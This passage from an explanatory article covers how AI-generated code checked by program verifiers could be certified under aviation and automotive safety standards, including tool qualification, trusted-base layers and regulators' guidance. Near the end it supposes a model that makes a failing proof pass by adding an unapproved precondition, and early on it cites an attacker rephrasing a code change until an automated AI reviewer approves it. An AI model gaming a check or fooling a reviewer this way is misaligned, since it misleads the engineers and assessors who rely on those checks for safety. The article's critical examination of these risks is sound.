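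At its strictest level, DO-178C requires independence for 30 of its 71 objectives, which means that someone other than the author, or a tool, must check the work. A program verifier serves well as that tool when it checks code against a contract. But if the same model wrote both the code and the contract, no independent person or tool has checked the contract against the high-level requirement.

A second model is a doubtful substitute for that person. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite work by Mitropoulos and colleagues (2026) in which an attacker kept presenting a code change in different ways until an automated reviewer approved it, and succeeded in every case tested. A verifier loop also retries until it gets a pass, but Dafny's verdict doesn't depend on how anyone presents the code.

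Structural coverage is a check on the tests. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code they exercised. If the tests never reach some line, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. A proof runs no code and therefore produces no coverage figures, so DO-333 asks for four other activities in their place. The AdaCore guide explains them for SPARK, and they would apply to the robot roughly as follows:

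| Activity in place of coverage | For the robot's controller |
|---|---|
| Verify every assumption behind the proof | Test or review the sensor driver, which must never supply an empty array |
| Check that the requirements are complete | Make sure every input condition has a required output, including silent sensors |
| Look for unintended data flow | Check that the result of `Nearest` depends only on the readings |
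| Look for extraneous code | Read through the code for parts that no requirement needs |

An assessor also wants evidence about the process. DO-178C has separate objectives for configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certifying authority. AdaCore's *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives* lists these apart from the work that AdaCore's tools support. In a verifier loop, the same prompt can produce a different program on a later run, so configuration management requires a team to store the accepted code itself, along with the exact version and settings of the verifier that passed it.

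ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 grade software by their own integrity levels but make similar demands. According to *Relation to safety standards*, a page by AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, developers must show that hazards such as crashes and missed deadlines are absent, through formal methods or tests with sufficient coverage, depending on how critical the software is. Car makers that want to use proof can follow a free reference process for using Ada and SPARK under ISO 26262, which AdaCore developed with the chip maker NVIDIA and announced in 2025.

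### Where a proof earns credit

Certification credit is an assessor's acceptance that an activity meets an objective. A proof earns the most credit at the lower end of the chain from requirements to code. According to AdaCore's guide, if a team writes its low-level requirements as SPARK contracts, the verifier GNATprove can show that the source code meets them. This proof replaces most of the manual code review, and under DO-333 it can also replace the tests of individual components.

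The credit for a proof doesn't cover the translation of requirements into contracts, which a person has to review, and AdaCore acknowledges that its tools cannot determine whether the requirements are right. The credit also doesn't automatically cover the machine code. Ordinary tests run the compiled program, so they check for compiler errors as well as programming errors. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) notes that this is why aerospace projects typically don't have to qualify their compilers. Replacing some of those tests with a proof about source code removes part of the reason for trusting the compiler.

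DO-333 therefore requires evidence that the properties proved for the source code still hold in the object code. AdaCore calls this an open topic but suggests compiling the SPARK contracts into the program as run-time checks and running the higher-level tests once. For `Nearest`, the program would then check both postconditions after every call. If no check fails, the compiler has probably preserved the contract, although the tests again cover only a sample of inputs.

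Proofs about compiled programs, like those from Anthropic and Theorem or from AlphaProof Code, avoid the problem, and DO-333 allows for them. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that the usual objectives for the object code stay the same, with an extra one about using formal methods. An assessor would presumably want a good argument that the formal model of the processor matches the real chip.

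A team doesn't have to prove everything. When GNATprove proves a function, it relies on the contracts of the functions it calls, as Dafny does, and tests can support a contract where a proof cannot. If the loop runs out of rounds on a difficult function, the team can test that function against its contract and keep the proofs of its callers.

This process is less routine than the documents suggest. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that such tools had rarely been qualified, and an undated article in Military Embedded Systems attributes slow adoption to a lack of general agreement on how to apply DO-333. A team that presents thousands of machine-written proofs may have an assessor who has rarely had to judge one.

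### Qualifying the checker instead of the model

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when a team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity and doesn't verify its output. The level depends on how critical the software is, from A (most critical) to D, and on what a fault in the tool could do. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, and Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, both set out the scheme:

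| What a fault in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the product | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also uses the tool's result to skip some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool at tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) has to meet 76 objectives, while a TQL-5 tool has to meet only 14. At TQL-5, the assessor checks only whether the tool does what the team needs it to do, not how it was developed.

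A code-generating model belongs in the first row, because its output becomes part of the product. Qualifying one at TQL-1 looks infeasible, because the developers would have to write requirements for the tool and trace them through its design, and nobody can do that for a language model's billions of learned parameters. But the model needs no qualification if the team verifies its output independently. The verifier then needs qualification, usually at TQL-5. The team can also switch to a newer model without requalifying anything, but a new version of the verifier would need fresh evidence.

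A passed proof covers only part of the verification that certification requires. Pothon lists six objectives for source code: it must comply with the low-level requirements, match the architecture, be verifiable, follow the coding standard, trace to the requirements, and be accurate and consistent. A Dafny proof of `Nearest` addresses compliance with the low-level requirements. Accuracy and consistency include worst-case running time, stack use and floating-point arithmetic, which need other tools or a human reviewer.

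An unqualified generator also earns less certification credit than a qualified one. Qualifying a generator involves tests similar to those a team would otherwise run on the generated code, so the team can test that code less. According to Pothon, a team using an unqualified generator can't reduce its testing this way, even if it has verified all its source code. A team using a verifier loop can still skip some component tests, but only because DO-333 accepts the proof in their place.

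The checker must also be unlikely to share the generator's faults. Pothon quotes DO-330, which gives separate development or a different technical approach as ways to achieve this. Pothon would question even two tools written in the same scripting language, because both depend on the same interpreter. This strictness is Pothon's own view, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject but could not agree on a paper. By Pothon's standard, a team would struggle to present two language models as dissimilar if both were trained on much the same public code and tend to make the same mistakes. A program verifier is much less likely to share a language model's faults because it works so differently.

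Under ISO 26262, the team assesses whether a fault in a tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely they would be to prevent or detect it. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification, so dependable checks on a model's output reduce the evidence the team must provide about the model itself. IEC 61508 sorts tools into those that cannot affect the executable program (T1), those that could miss a fault in it (T2), and those that contribute to it (T3). A language model that writes code would be T3, and a verifier would be T2.

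### The trusted base from requirement to machine code

Every layer on which the safety argument depends needs some evidence behind it. For the robot, the trusted base would include:

| Layer | What could be wrong | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The stopping distance assumes a dry floor | Hazard analysis, track tests |
| Contract | It ignores silent sensors | Review by someone who didn't write it |
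| Translator, if the verifier cannot read the code directly | The formal model behaves differently from the code | A proof that translation preserves meaning, tool qualification |
| Verifier and solver | They accept a false condition | Tool qualification |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves differently from the source | Tests with contracts switched on, or a verified compiler such as CompCert |
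| Operating system and drivers | They break an assumption in the proof | Tests, their own certification evidence |
| Processor and sensors | They depart from their documented behaviour | Tests on the real hardware |

Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* lists work that remains after an AI agent has finished a SPARK proof: checking the generated machine code, validating how the program runs, and considering possible faults in the prover.

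The table omits the model because the verifier should reject any code that breaks the contract. However, the model is part of the trusted base if it also wrote the contract and nobody reviewed that contract. The script that runs the loop could also be a weak point, since it has to keep the contract fixed and read the verifier's result correctly. A team can largely remove that risk by running the verifier once more on the final files, outside the loop, against the approved contract.

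FORGE, the loop that produced Java controllers for three robots, shows how much work the translators can add to certification. Wei and colleagues can confirm that the same Java always produces identical formal models, that every requirement links to code, and that the proofs aren't vacuous. But an assessor could not rely on these checks to show that the models mean the same as the Java, because a translator with a bug would produce the same wrong model every time. Wei and colleagues leave showing that equivalence, and qualifying the translators, to future work. Until then, they offer FORGE's output for an engineer to review and trace, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

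FORGE uses its translators in the less demanding role. They only supply evidence about the Java, so a faulty translator might hide an error but could not insert one. If Claude had instead written a model in the RoboChart language, an existing tool would have generated the certified code in C, and that tool would have needed qualification for the job. The Java would still need a compiler and a runtime system that the assessor accepts.

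If nobody has qualified FORGE's translators, someone who can read its formal models has to compare them with the Java code. FORGE was meant to make that expertise unnecessary, and Wei and colleagues stress that developers never have to read the models.

### What regulators and standards bodies have published

Most recent aviation documents cover AI that runs inside a product, such as a neural network that detects other aircraft. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, published in November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* notes that generative AI will be addressed later. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. A controller produced by a verifier loop contains no AI when it runs,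 so guidance on training data or on monitoring a model in service mostly does not apply to it.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". It added that an organisation relying on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This extends the existing DO-178C principle to AI, although EASA doesn't discuss code generators specifically. Detailed guidance may follow, since Waller's November 2025 presentation in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools among the agency's work for 2024–2027.

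Outside aviation, the closest document is a draft specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope, as published by the British standards body BSI, includes using AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of June workshop slides from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also list an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, for publication at the end of 2026.

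Neither EASA's conference paper nor ELISA's slides mention a certified product containing code from a verifier loop. That is weak evidence that no such product exists, because manufacturers rarely publish how they developed certified software. Wei and colleagues describe their results only as a step toward certification.

### Existing practice and the validation of requirements

Wei and colleagues argue that a verifier loop suits the way engineers already build critical software, in which a person writes the specification and tools check the implementation. Engineers are also used to restricting a programming language so that they can check the result. They have done this with MISRA C and with several earlier subsets of Java for critical systems, though the Java subsets are mostly meant to protect timing and memory use rather than to make translation easier. AdaCore takes a similar view in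 "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code", its announcement of GNAT Foundry, a product for AI-generated SPARK, and proposes proving every line. AdaCore sells the tools for doing so, but DO-178C's rules on tool output support the basic argument.

The opposing worry is that easily produced proofs will displace the validation of requirements, which means checking that they describe the right behaviour. A loop can report tens of thousands of proved conditions, as Philipp's did. A week spent asking drivers and maintenance staff what could go wrong produces no comparable number, and a manager under pressure could easily cut it. In the British study of control-system incidents, the specification was the primary cause far more often than design and implementation, which suggests that cutting this work would be a mistake.

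Proofs can also help with validation. The failed proof of `MustStop` after the change for silent sensors would raise a question that tests might have missed: what the robot should do if every sensor is silent. But a model told only to make the proof pass could settle this question by adding a precondition that at least one sensor always works. An assessor would have good reason to ask who approved each precondition and why they believed it would hold on the real robot.
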